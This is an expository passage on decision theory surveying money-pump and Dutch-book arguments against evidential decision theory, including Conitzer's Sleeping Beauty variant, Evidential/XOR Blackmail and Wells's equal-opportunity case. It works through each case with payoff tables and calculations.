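| Bet 2 on Tuesday | no bet | +$9 | +$9 | no bet |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

Beauty accepts bet 1 under either theory, because on Sunday it is worth 1/2 × 22 − 1/2 × 20 = 1.

Suppose she then wakes in a white room. This rules out the last column of the table. Each of the other three columns contains exactly one white awakening, so halfers and thirders should agree that each column has a probability of 1/3. So she is 2/3 confident that the second coin landed opposite. A CDT agent values bet 2 at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses it.

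An EDT agent also asks what accepting would tell her about the black room. Everything about the bets is the same for white and black, so if she accepts in this room, she has almost certainly accepted, or will accept, in the other. If the second coin landed opposite, she expects to make the bet twice and gain $18. If it landed grey, she makes the bet once and loses $24:

V(accept) = 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

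V(refuse) = 0

So she accepts. If she wakes in a black room, she accepts by the same reasoning, and she loses $2 in every column.

On Sunday she would have rejected a plan to accept bet 2 in both rooms, because it gains $18 in two of the four columns and loses $24 in the other two, for an expected value of −$3. In the white room, she correctly rules out one of the losing columns, but that is the only column in which accepting in a black room would have lost her money. She therefore counts the black room's winnings and leaves out its losses, which Conitzer compares to selection bias. In the black room she makes the same mistake about the white room's losses.

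The agent could not make this mistake if she kept her memory. On waking in a white room on Monday, she would know the day and would be only 50 per cent confident of "opposite". Bet 2 would then be worth −3, even if accepting it meant that she would also accept on Tuesday, so she would refuse it. Without her memory, she is misled because she can see both colours. If the second coin lands opposite, she sees both white and black, and each time she reasons as if she were seeing that colour for the first time.

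Some EDT agents would therefore pay to avoid learning the colour of the room. Suppose someone offers Beauty tinted glasses that make white and black look alike but still let her recognise grey. On the usual version of halfing, she would remain 50 per cent confident of "opposite" when she woke in a white or black room. She would value accepting bet 2 at −3 and refuse it. On Sunday she would pay up to $3 for the glasses, although she could get the same protection for nothing by refusing bet 2 whatever colour she saw. The glasses would not help a thirder, who would be 2/3 confident of "opposite" with or without them.

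Conitzer notes that his variant has much the same structure as Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty, a version of the original problem in which Beauty sees a red or blue piece of paper when she wakes. Halfers disagree about whether seeing the paper should lower Beauty's credence in heads to 1/3. Conitzer added the grey room so that she always wakes twice, which makes the credences in his Dutch book much harder to dispute.

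### Whether the choices are evidence about each other

This result depends on the assumption that Beauty's choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other. In the original problem the two awakenings are indistinguishable, so she can hardly doubt that she chooses the same way at both. But the white and black rooms look different, and she could in principle accept in one and refuse in the other. If her choice in the white room were no evidence about her choice in the black room, she would value bet 2 at −2 and refuse it, and by Briggs's proof a halfer who followed EDT would be safe from the Dutch book.

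Her choices in the two rooms don't have to be perfectly correlated for her to accept. Let a be her credence that she accepts in the black room given that she accepts in the white room, and let b be her credence that she accepts in the black room given that she refuses in the white room. The news value of accepting minus that of refusing is −2 + 6 × (a − b), so she accepts whenever a − b is greater than 1/3. Conitzer points out that she would still accept if she were only 99 per cent sure that she would choose alike in both rooms, but she could be far less sure than that and still accept.

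Conitzer defends the assumption with an analogy. If we see Kim being kind to someone standing on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know of a relevant difference between the two sides. He grants that Beauty could have evidence of such a difference, such as a brain scan showing that she uses separate parts of her brain to make decisions in white and black rooms. But if the scan instead showed that colour has no influence on her decisions, it would be unreasonable for her to treat the choices as unrelated.

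EDT takes the agent's credences as given, including those about how closely the choices are related. An EDT agent with the first scan can refuse bet 2. But the argument needs only one possible agent who has good evidence of a connection and follows EDT correctly. By Gustafsson's principle that there is no rational luck, EDT can't be defended on the grounds that most of its followers will never see the second scan.

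Beauty could avoid the loss if she were already certain what she does in black rooms. Her choice in the white room would then give her no evidence about it, and she would refuse bet 2. This is a form of the tickle defence. But an agent with that much self-knowledge would also know what she does at her other awakenings in the original problem. A halfer who follows EDT escapes Hitchcock's bets only because her choice is evidence about those awakenings, so this self-knowledge would make her exploitable again. A thirder could use the defence safely, but she would then bet exactly as CDT recommends.

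Another way to avoid the Dutch book is to count a choice as evidence only about choices made with exactly the same information. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) defines equilibria for EDT in this way. An agent who considers changing how she acts in a white room assumes that she makes the same change whenever she is in a white room, but follows her original strategy everywhere else. Under this definition she would refuse bet 2. The definition is reasonable for equilibria, but as a general rule for belief it would require the agent with the second scan to ignore good evidence about herself. EDT is supposed to use all the evidence an act provides, so this restriction changes the theory.

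### What the bookie knows

Hitchcock also described a Dutch book that fails, to show how easily a bookie can gain an unfair advantage. On Sunday, a thirder pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 on heads. On Monday, she pays $20 for a ticket worth $30 on tails, which guarantees a $5 loss. The scheme works only if the bookie never repeats the second offer on Tuesday, because if she bought that ticket on both days after tails, she would finish $5 ahead. So the bookie has to know what day it is, or someone who knows has to stop him on Tuesday. If Beauty knew that he made the offer only on Mondays, she could work out the day from the offer and would refuse.

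Conitzer's argument meets even the strict standard on superior information, which the baseball case failed. The bookie needs to know only the colour of the room, which Beauty can see too. He could sleep and wake when she does and take the same drug. She can also know his whole plan in advance, and she learns nothing from his offers, since he makes one in every white or black room.

Beauty is certain to lose $2, since she would be $2 better off in all four outcomes if she turned down every bet. Even if she realises on Sunday that she will accept bet 2 whenever the bookie offers it, she still takes bet 1, because she expects to lose $3 on average without it and exactly $2 with it. She cannot use Beatrice's defence, because she is certain that she will follow EDT correctly.

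### Whether forgetting is to blame

Beauty's damaged memory does not by itself explain her loss, because a CDT agent who takes the same drug accepts bet 1, refuses bet 2 and expects to gain $1. Conitzer also gives a version in which nobody forgets anything, with the white and black awakenings replaced by two women, White and Black. They are psychological twins and share a bank account that both want to increase. With probability 1/4 only White wakes, with probability 1/4 only Black wakes, and otherwise both wake in separate rooms. If each woman treats her own choice as evidence of the other's, they both accept bet 2, and the account always loses $2.

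This version is less convincing as evidence of irrationality, because Hedden's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma fits two people better than one. Unlike the prisoners, however, White and Black want exactly the same thing. Using two bookies with a joint account, one for each woman, would remove any advantage in information.

A halfer who follows CDT has a different defense for losing money. In the 2008 discussion *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz compares her to someone playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin. Suppose she can pay $40 at each awakening for a ticket that pays $100 on heads. If she doesn't buy at any other awakening, buying now is worth $10 and refusing nothing. If she does buy at the other awakening, buying now is worth −$10 and refusing −$20. Buying is better by $10 in both cases, so she buys every time and loses $10 on average. Schwarz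 thinks this is rational, because she controls only her present choice and can't make herself refuse on both days.

This excuse doesn't apply to an EDT agent in Conitzer's case. When she evaluates bet 2, she compares accepting in both rooms with refusing in both, a comparison that Schwarz's halfer cannot make. She also knows that on Sunday she thought refusing in both was better. She gets the comparison wrong because she makes it after seeing a colour, when what she learns about her other choice applies to only some of the outcomes that choice would affect.

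### How far the result favours causal decision theory

Conitzer proved that in what he calls additive games, a thirder who follows CDT always maximizes her expected payoff, as judged on Sunday. In these games, the payoff from each choice doesn't depend on the other choices, and no choice affects what Beauty later learns or how often she wakes. Ordinary bets meet these conditions, so no Dutch book made of them can exploit her.

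Outside additive games, CDT can do badly. In his Three Awakenings game, there is no coin, and Beauty presses Left or Right on each of three days. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. She believes that she makes the same choice on both of the other days. If that choice is Left, pressing Right today raises her total from $200 to $300. If it is Right, pressing Right today raises her total from nothing to $100. A CDT agent therefore presses Right every time and receives $100, while an EDT agent presses Left every time and receives $200.

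Part of the CDT agent's trouble is that she does not randomize. If Beauty presses Right with a probability of about 0.15 each day, independently of the other days, she averages about $221, and CDT gives her no reason to abandon this plan once she has adopted it. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that a thirder who follows CDT can always stick to the best plan in such problems. But she can also stick to worse plans, such as always pressing Right.

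Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend this result to problems with predictors. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, she fills the opaque box at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. Her forecasts are right 75 per cent of the time. The agent resembles Beauty, since it chooses once after heads and twice after tails, and a thirder gives a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation. Taking one box is then better by 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 ≈ $332,667, even under CDT. But if a tiny change in the agent's strategy can cause a sudden jump in what the predictor does, there are cases in which no reasonable self-locating credences lead CDT to the best plan.

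Most of the later work is about which credences Beauty should have, or how to compute good strategies for agents who forget. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, criticizes the assumption that Beauty should maximize the expected value of her bets. He assumes instead that she uses the betting strategy that does best over a very long run, and finds that halfers remain open to Dutch books while thirders do not. This result supports thirding, but it doesn't protect EDT from Conitzer's bets, which exploit both halfers and thirders.

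Conitzer's argument applies when an agent's act is evidence about similar choices, whether her own or a twin's, but not when it is evidence about a brain lesion or the contents of a box. He suggests that someone could therefore follow EDT only in the second kind of case, though he doubts that anyone can separate the two kinds coherently. Newcomb's problem shows the difficulty, because if the predictor simulates the agent, her act is evidence about both a similar choice and the contents of a box.

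## 2014 to 2020: the honest message that makes an evidential agent pay

In a case from November 2014, an EDT agent with a perfect memory gives away $100 million after reading one true e-mail. Mary, by contrast, loses money over a long run of baseball games, and Beauty loses it because a drug makes her forget. *Exploiting EDT* (Fallenstein 2014) presents the e-mail case, which Fallenstein developed with Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. The two then published it as the Evidential Blackmail problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*.

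### The rumour and the e-mail

The agent is a computer program that has grown rich on the stock market. It has heard a rumour about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An AI researcher can find out whether there is a scandal. He also has the agent's source code and is extremely good at predicting how such programs respond to simple requests. The agent knows all this, and knows that he is honest.

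The researcher could sell the agent what he finds out, but Fallenstein points out that information about such an unlikely event isn't worth much. Even if a warning let the agent avoid the whole loss, it would pay at most 0.004 × $150 million = $600,000 for it. So the researcher does something else:

1. He finds out whether there is a scandal.
2. He predicts whether the agent would pay him $100 million if he asked by e-mail.
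3. He sends the e-mail if there is no scandal and he predicts that the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. Otherwise he sends nothing.

In the e-mail he explains this whole procedure and asks for the money. He adds that one of the two conditions for sending it holds, without revealing which. If he never makes a wrong prediction, there are four possible outcomes:

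| | No scandal | Scandal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would pay | E-mail arrives, agent loses $100 million | No e-mail, agent loses $150 million |
| The agent would refuse | No e-mail, agent loses nothing | E-mail arrives, agent loses $150 million |

Once the agent has read the e-mail, it can rule out both outcomes in which no e-mail arrives. If it pays, there is no scandal, and if it refuses, there is one:

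V(pay | e-mail) = −$100 million

V(refuse | e-mail) = −$150 million

An EDT agent therefore pays, and would have paid any amount below $150 million. A CDT agent refuses, because paying leaves it $100 million worse off, however likely it thinks a scandal is.

"Blackmail" is a loose name for this, because the researcher didn't cause the scandal, can't prevent it, and doesn't threaten to reveal it. He makes his money by arranging for payment to be evidence that there is no scandal.

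### A case designed to defeat the tickle defence

Fallenstein was unhappy with the smoking gene as the standard argument against EDT, because an AI system would know its own utility function and so could use the tickle defence. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* presents the e-mail case as a problem where this defence does not apply.

Even an agent that knows everything about its own desires can't learn by introspection whether there is a scandal. But the e-mail and the researcher's perfect record make it certain that it will pay if and only if there is no scandal. As long as it is certain of that, refusing implies a scandal, however well it knows itself.

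Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, retell the story with a homeowner who has heard that termites may have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor writes to ask her for $1,000. He sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay. They call this version XOR Blackmail, after the abbreviation for "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both). They prefer it to the smoking case because the smoker has to be uncertain about his own desires, and because the tickle defence can answer the smoking case but not this one. They conclude that EDT is "fatally flawed".

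*Cheating Death in Damascus* claimed in its 2017 abstract that EDT and CDT both face "fatal counterexamples". The abstract of the journal version (Levinstein and Soares 2020) omits the word "fatal".

MIRI's *New paper* (2017), the announcement of the conference version, makes the broader claim that the modifications which get EDT to smoke cannot get it to refuse in XOR Blackmail. This is too strong, because ratifiability, at least in Skyrms's version, gets EDT to do both. If the agent has decided to pay, it is sure that there is no scandal, and by the CDT formula refusing would save it $100 million, so paying is not ratifiable. If it has decided to refuse, it is sure that there is a scandal, and paying would only cost it another $100 million, so refusing is ratifiable and a ratificationist refuses.

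However, this repair has the same drawbacks as in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent that has read the e-mail has no reason, by its own standards, to adopt the test, because adopting it would raise its expected loss from $100 million to $150 million.

### Whether the agent can predict its own payment

In a comment on Fallenstein's post, Abram Demski tried to apply the tickle defence anyway. If the argument for paying is sound, the agent can follow it and work out that the researcher has predicted payment. The agent should still believe this when it considers refusing. A scandal is therefore no more likely if it refuses than if it pays, so it should refuse, which contradicts the assumption that the argument for paying was sound.

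Demski thought this objection failed. He argued that an agent considering refusal is likely to be considering a situation where the argument for paying fails and the researcher foresaw this. He supported his answer with the chicken rule. If the agent can prove which act it will perform, it must do something else. Otherwise, it performs the act with the highest news value. Under this rule, the agent can never be sure in advance that it will pay. But it knows that the researcher's prediction is correct, so refusing is still evidence of a scandal, and the agent pays.

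The chicken rule also deals with a technical problem. An agent that is certain it will pay can't assign a news value to refusing, because a probability conditional on a zero-probability event is undefined. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* mentions the option of making the agent uncertain about its own act, but finds this unsatisfactory.

Demski's answer is sensitive to how the rule works. Suppose that the agent must do the opposite of what it expects whenever it is more than 99 per cent sure, even if it has no proof. Suppose also that before hearing from the researcher it is only 30 per cent confident that it would pay. When the e-mail arrives, its confidence rises to

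0.996 × 0.3 / (0.996 × 0.3 + 0.004 × 0.7) ≈ 0.991

because someone who would refuse gets the e-mail only in the rare event of a scandal. The rule now makes the agent refuse. It keeps its money, but only through a device for keeping its probabilities well defined, and it still regards refusing as terrible news.

The tickle objection has more force if the researcher can foresee only the agent's settled disposition, and not a last-minute glitch. Suppose an agent is disposed to pay and could refuse only because of such a glitch. Refusing would then be no evidence of a scandal, so the agent would see no reason to give up its $100 million, and it would not be disposed to pay after all. An agent disposed to refuse has no similar reason to change. The exploit therefore needs a researcher who foresees what the agent will actually do, including any second thoughts. Both versions of the story stipulate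 such a researcher, which is legitimate by the standards for money pumps because the situation only has to be possible.

How the researcher predicts the agent's choice could also matter. If he does it by running a copy of the agent and showing it the e-mail, he does so whether or not there is a scandal. An agent reading the e-mail then can't tell whether it is the original or the copy. Assume that the copy cares about the original's money, and that the agent expects both to choose alike. If it reasons like a halfer, it remains 0.4 per cent confident of a scandal, because a copy would be reading the e-mail in either case. It then values paying at −$100.2 million and refusing at −$0.6 million, so it refuses. A thirder values them at about −$100.1 million and −$1.2 million, and refuses too. To exploit such an agent, the researcher would have to convince it that he had predicted its choice by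 analysing its code without running it.

### How accurate the predictor must be

A perfect predictor is a convenient simplification, but the case doesn't always need one. Let q be the agent's initial credence in the disaster, r the predictor's accuracy, L the loss that the disaster causes and D the amount demanded. Assume that the predictor is equally accurate about payers and refusers, and that his errors have nothing to do with whether there is a disaster. An honest message now has to refer to what he has predicted, since he may be wrong about what the agent will do. By conditionalization:

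Pr(disaster | message, pay) = q(1 − r) / (q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r)

Pr(disaster | message, refuse) = qr / (qr + (1 − q)(1 − r))

An EDT agent pays if the second probability exceeds the first by more than D / L. Soares and Levinstein give no initial probability for the termites, so the last row below assumes 1 per cent.

| Case | Initial credence | Loss | Demand | EDT pays if accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
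| Scandal | 0.4% | $150 million | $100 million | about 99.8% |
| Scandal, with a smaller demand | 0.4% | $150 million | $1 million | about 68% |
| Termites | 1% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | about 51% |

A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time is easily accurate enough to make an EDT agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, but he could not collect $100 million here. If 100,000 agents faced this rumour and would all refuse to pay, 400 of them would have a scandal, and the researcher would correctly send 396 of those the e-mail. He would also wrongly send it to 996 of the 99,600 agents without a scandal, because he makes a mistake about 1 per cent of them. Only 28 per cent of the refusers who hear from him would therefore have a scandal. This gives refusing a news value of about −$43 million, which is better than paying $100 million, so an EDT agent refuses. The researcher would have to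 lower his demand to a little under $42.7 million for the agent to pay.

The termite letter works even with a much less accurate predictor because the demand is small compared with the damage. At 60 per cent accuracy, the homeowner's probability of termites is about 1.5 per cent if she refuses and 0.7 per cent if she pays. This difference is worth about $8,200 to her, so she considers the $1,000 worth paying.

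But the exploit is harder than the figure of 51 per cent makes it look, because the predictor must have that accuracy relative to everything the homeowner knows about herself. Someone who guesses from her age or her record of paying bills might do better than a coin toss, but she knows those facts too. Once she has taken them into account, her choice may give her no further evidence about his guess. So the tickle defence fails in XOR Blackmail when the predictor is perfect, but it regains much of its force against the weak predictors people might actually meet.

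### Payers and refusers

Whether paying is a mistake is a separate question. Before the researcher investigates, the agent can compare a policy of paying whenever it gets the e-mail with a policy of refusing. With a perfect predictor, the expected losses are:

Paying: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

Refusing: 0.996 × $0 + 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

At this stage, the agent's policy gives no evidence about the scandal, so an EDT agent would calculate these same losses. It would prefer to be an agent that refuses, by a margin of $99.6 million.

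If there is a scandal, a payer and a refuser both lose $150 million. If there is none, the payer loses $100 million and the refuser loses nothing. Paying is therefore a dominated plan, but it isn't a certain loss compared with refusing, because when there is a scandal the payer never hears from the researcher and so never pays him.

In Soares and Levinstein's slightly different version of the argument, a homeowner who pays loses $1,001,000 if she has termites and $1,000 if she doesn't, while one who refuses loses $1,000,000 or nothing. Refusing is therefore better in both cases. But if the predictor never errs, nobody loses $1,001,000, because he doesn't send the letter to payers who have termites. They state the central point more carefully when they say that paying changes only the circumstances in which the letter arrives. A payer gets it when her house is sound and a refuser gets it when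 her house is infested, but termites are equally common in both groups.

Melas Kyriazi's lecture notes *XOR Blackmail* (2023) work through the reversal with small numbers. The probability of termites is 10 per cent, removing them costs 100 and the demand is 10. The homeowner chooses her policy with a fair coin, which keeps both policies possible. Before she knows whether a letter will come, a policy of paying is worth −0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = −19 and refusing is worth −10. Given that she has received a letter, paying is worth −10 and refusing is worth −100.

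Newcomb's problem contains no such reversal. An EDT agent that thinks about the boxes in advance wants to be a one-boxer, and later it takes one box. A small change to the researcher's procedure makes the e-mail case similar. Suppose he always sends the e-mail, but creates a scandal himself only if he predicts that the agent will refuse. With no other source of scandal, payers lose $100 million and refusers lose $150 million. An EDT agent would then approve of paying both before and after the e-mail arrived, and its dispute with CDT would be the familiar one about whether to act on the correlation between its choice and the prediction. In Fallenstein's version, the EDT agent pays once the e-mail arrives, even though it disapproved of paying beforehand.

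### The case for paying once the message has arrived

Some defenders of EDT hold that an agent that has received the e-mail is correct to pay. The combinations in which no e-mail arrives are no longer possible, and of the two that remain, the one in which the agent pays is $50 million better. On their view, it doesn't matter what would have been a good policy yesterday. Similarly, the bettor at the races should not back Red Cadeaux just because it was the favourite before he heard about the limp.

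This is the same dispute about averages as in Mary's case. Imagine 1,000 separate rumours with Fallenstein's figures, of which 4 turn out to be true.

| | E-mails received | Average loss per e-mail | Paid to the researcher | Lost to scandals | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 996 | $100 million | $99.6 billion | $0.6 billion | $100.2 billion |
| Always refuses | 4 | $150 million | $0 | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |

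Payers do better than refusers per e-mail but far worse per rumour. Ahmed and Price would compare only agents who have received the same message, and payers do better in that comparison. As in the baseball case, though, how an agent responds determines how many messages it gets, and a payer gets almost all of its e-mails because it is a payer.

The e-mail case also avoids the difficulty that made Mary's story look incoherent, because the researcher can always stay silent. This lets him follow his procedure without saying anything false, whatever the agent is disposed to do and whether or not there is a scandal. The rate of scandals is 0.4 per cent regardless of the agent's disposition. A defender of EDT therefore can't dismiss the case by saying that its probabilities conflict.

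The defender is then left claiming that an agent may rationally do something it would have paid to prevent. This claim is consistent, but the case differs from that of the bettor at the races, who would have approved in advance of switching horses. The EDT agent would not have approved in advance of paying, even though it could foresee exactly what the e-mail would contain.

### Charging for a spam filter

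Demski also pointed out in the comments that an EDT agent which knew about the researcher's plans would try to avoid hearing from him, for example by sending his e-mails to the spam folder and blocking his calls. Fallenstein agreed, and compared this with a CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor has studied it, such an agent would pay for a potion that left it unable to lift more than one box.

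Neither of them put a price on the spam filter, but Fallenstein's figures determine one, and the result is a stricter pump than the original case. It is a worked extension of their exchange, not a published result. Suppose that before the researcher has looked into the rumour, someone offers to block his e-mail for a fee. The agent has three plans:

| Plan | No scandal | Scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the filter for a fee F | −F | −$150 million − F |
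| Do without it, pay if asked | −$100 million | −$150 million |
| Do without it, refuse if asked | $0 | −$150 million |

The agent reasons backwards. It will pay if it gets the e-mail, so it expects to lose $100.2 million without the filter and $0.6 million plus the fee with it. It therefore buys the filter at any price below $99.6 million. If the fee is $50 million, the agent is certain to end up $50 million worse off than if it had declined the filter and refused the researcher's demand, whether or not there is a scandal.

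The homeowner with the 1 per cent chance of termites is in the same position on a smaller scale. Paying $1,000 whenever she gets the letter costs her $990 more on average than refusing, so she would pay up to $990 to avoid receiving it.

Good's theorem does not apply here, because his proof gives each finding a single probability, while the probability that the e-mail arrives is 0.996 if the agent would pay and 0.004 if it would refuse. Buying the filter is not good news in itself, unlike declining to look in Optional Newcomb. The agent buys it only to stop itself from doing what EDT will later recommend.

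For the same reason, this pump is more damaging to EDT than Optional Newcomb is. In Optional Newcomb, the agent paid to avoid a later choice that followers of CDT and EDT would both make, whereas here EDT recommends paying the researcher and CDT does not. Gustafsson's reply in defence of money pumps therefore applies unchanged. The better plan costs nothing to carry out, and the agent fails to carry it out only because it follows EDT.

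The seller of the filter doesn't need to know anything that the agent doesn't. The researcher could sell it himself, by promising not to write, if he did so before investigating the rumour. The filter case therefore avoids an objection that a strict critic could still raise against the original case, that the agent merely lost to someone better informed.

The agent may also lose more than the fee. Anyone who knows how they would respond to the researcher's e-mail can reliably learn from it whether there is a scandal. A refuser who gets it learns that there is one, just as a homeowner who would refuse learns from the letter that the house has termites, without paying for an inspection. An agent that blocks the message gives up this warning, which might have been worth up to $600,000 to the investor.

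### Whether it is a money pump

Fallenstein first described the e-mail case as a way to "money-pump" EDT agents. Daniel Dewey commented that he found it easier to understand as a way to make an agent that wants to manage the news pay a lot to do so. Fallenstein admitted not having thought about whether "money-pump" was the right term, and changed the post to say that EDT agents will pay someone to manage the news for them. Demski's remark about the spam folder counts against the new wording too, because an agent that knows the plan in advance would rather not have the service.

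Dewey wasn't sure of the definition either, but took a money pump to be a way of extracting an arbitrary amount from an agent, for example by repeatedly leading it round a loop of preferences. The e-mail case does not fit that description, because the agent's preferences at any one time do not form a loop and the researcher needs a new rumour for each payment.

Gustafsson's definition requires only that the agent knowingly pay for something it could have kept for free, and the original case nearly meets it. The researcher collects only from agents that had no scandal to fear and could have refused. But the case involves a single choice, and if there is a scandal, the agent pays nothing and loses no more than a refuser. With the filter, the agent makes a sequence of choices, knows every offer beforehand, and pays in every state for protection it could have had for free by refusing, so that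 version is a money pump in Gustafsson's sense. The remaining objection is that an EDT agent could not have refused, given what it knew it would do on reading the e-mail.

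## 2019 to 2021: comparing the theories on equal terms, and the losses of causal decision theory

An EDT agent that buys the spam filter ends up poorer than a CDT agent, which has no use for a filter because it would refuse the researcher's demand anyway. In Newcomb's problem, the EDT agent ends up richer. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, argued that a gap in wealth is evidence about rationality only if the agents had the same opportunities. He then designed a case in which the agents have the same opportunities and the EDT agent still ends up poorer. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, described cases in which CDT agents lose money.

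### Blue eyes and fair coins

Wells begins with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which an observer looks at each player, instead of predicting their choice, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she judges that the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and becomes very rich. Green takes both boxes and usually collects $1,000. Blue still chooses badly, because he leaves $1,000 behind each time. Green could not have done better with the boxes in front of him.

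Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are rich for the same reason Blue is. If the predictor works from a brain scan, she rewards people for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. The analogy is imperfect because Blue knows the colour of his eyes, so taking one box gives him no news about it, and even under EDT he should take both. In Newcomb's problem, the choice does give the agent news about the property. The two theories differ on whether that news should matter, so the comparison will mostly persuade people who already favour taking both boxes.

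Wells thinks a fair test gives everyone the same chance of a good box. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, and players can either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Watson takes it for free and gains $1,000 on average, while Dudley pays and loses $2,000 on average. Both find the cheque half the time, so Dudley does worse only because of his choices.

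### The coin, the light and the fee

Nobody needs a decision theory to see that Dudley is foolish. Wells's main case adds a predictor and a light, which lead an EDT agent to do what Dudley does:

1. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts the cheque in the box if it lands heads, or the invoice if it lands tails.
2. A predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay $3,000 for the box or take it for free.
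3. She turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and she expects the agent to take it for free. She turns the light off if the box holds the invoice and she expects the agent to pay. In the other two cases she tosses a coin to decide.
4. The agent may look at the light, or pay a fee of $2,000 to choose without seeing it.
5. The agent pays for the box or takes it for free.

Suppose the predictor never errs and the agent has looked. If the light is on and the agent pays for the box, she must have foreseen this. She would have turned the light off if the box had held the invoice, so it holds the cheque. If the agent takes the box for free, the cheque is only twice as likely as the invoice. When the light is off, similar reasoning gives the second column:

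| News value of | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Taking it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

Paying has the higher news value in both columns, so an EDT agent that looks at the light will pay $3,000 for a box it could have taken for free. Before the agent looks, its choice about the box is no evidence about the coin, so it prefers taking the box for free, which is worth $1,000, to paying for it, which is worth −$2,000. The agent can foresee that it would pay for the box after looking, so it pays the $2,000 fee to prevent this.

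A CDT agent looks at the light and takes the box for free. This is $3,000 better than paying, whatever its credence in the cheque, so its choice doesn't depend on what it expects itself to do. That isn't true in the baseball case, where Wells shows that a CDT agent that knows its own habits would pay to silence the predictor too.

| Plan | Cheque | Invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee, take the box for free (EDT) | $4,000 | −$6,000 |
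| Look, take the box for free (CDT) | $6,000 | −$4,000 |
| Look, pay for the box | $3,000 | −$7,000 |

The EDT agent therefore ends up exactly $2,000 poorer than a CDT agent with the same box. On average, it loses $1,000 a round, while the CDT agent gains $1,000. Wells concludes with the question "when it's fair, why ya poor?", a taunt aimed at one-boxers.

This money pump works in the same way as the spam filter. Wells's version makes the comparison with CDT cleaner, because half of all boxes contain the cheque whichever theory people follow. But it needs a good predictor. Wells repeats the calculation for a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. With his other figures unchanged, the agent stops paying for the box if the predictor's accuracy falls below about 97 per cent. If the box cost $1,000 instead of $3,000, an accuracy of about 70 per cent would be enough.

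An EDT agent that could commit in advance to looking and then taking the box for free would do so and lose nothing. Some philosophers infer that the agent loses money because it can't make this commitment, and that the loss therefore doesn't count against EDT. Wells replies that the CDT agent can't commit in advance either, yet it keeps its money.

### Whether the two agents face the same problem

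Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells had not described any decision problem in which followers of EDT have the same opportunities as followers of CDT but end up poorer. He extracted four possible decision problems from Wells's example and argued that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each, though they typically have better opportunities.

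The central objection, as Weatherson explains it, is that the agents have different evidence about what will happen next when they decide about the fee. The EDT agent knows that if it looks, it will pay $3,000 for the box, and the CDT agent knows that it won't. Looking is therefore a much worse prospect for the EDT agent. A CDT agent that expected to convert to EDT before seeing the light would pay the fee too.

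This is a good defence of paying the fee, but it doesn't excuse the purchase that the fee prevents. The agents have different credences about their later acts only because they follow different theories. Weatherson adds that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer expects the opaque box to be full and a two-boxer expects it to be empty. If such a difference makes a comparison unfair, defenders of EDT can't use the wealth of one-boxers as an argument for their theory.

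They might prefer to consider only agents who have already seen whether the light is on. When it is on, those who pay for the box average $3,000 and those who take it for free average $2,667. When it is off, the averages are −$3,667 and −$4,000 respectively. Those who pay do better in both cases, but they see the light on only a quarter of the time, compared with three quarters for the others. Overall, those who pay average −$2,000 and those who take the box for free average $1,000. The baseball case had the same reversal, and there too the agent's own way of choosing affected which group it was likely to be in.

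### What a fair comparison would be

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2019) explores the idea of equal opportunity through an argument between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $10,000 and the predictor is 90 per cent accurate. Erica points out that, over many rounds, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $110,000.

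Chloe objects that Erica's rounds contain far more full boxes. She proposes to judge each choice by what the alternative would have earned from the same boxes, which is the ratifiability test again. Over Chloe's own rounds, one-boxing would have averaged only $100,000, so by that standard she has done as well as she could.

Erica's answer is a game with two doors. A predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time puts $100 behind whichever door he expects the contestant not to open. Someone who always opens the black door averages $20 and would have averaged $80 by opening the white one. The same is true with the colours swapped, so both choices fail Chloe's test. Chloe tries opening each door half the time, which would average $50 if the predictor couldn't foresee which door she would open. But he can, so she will average $20. Erica sees no reason for Chloe to judge her strategy by rounds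 she knows she will never play.

Chloe finally settles on comparing the wealth each choice creates, meaning what it earns minus what the alternative would have earned in the same rounds. They test this on a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if a 90 per cent accurate predictor expected the contestant to take Y, and nothing otherwise.

| Choice | Average payoff | Average the alternative would have earned | Wealth created |
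|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $910,000 | −$10,000 |
| Both boxes | $110,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

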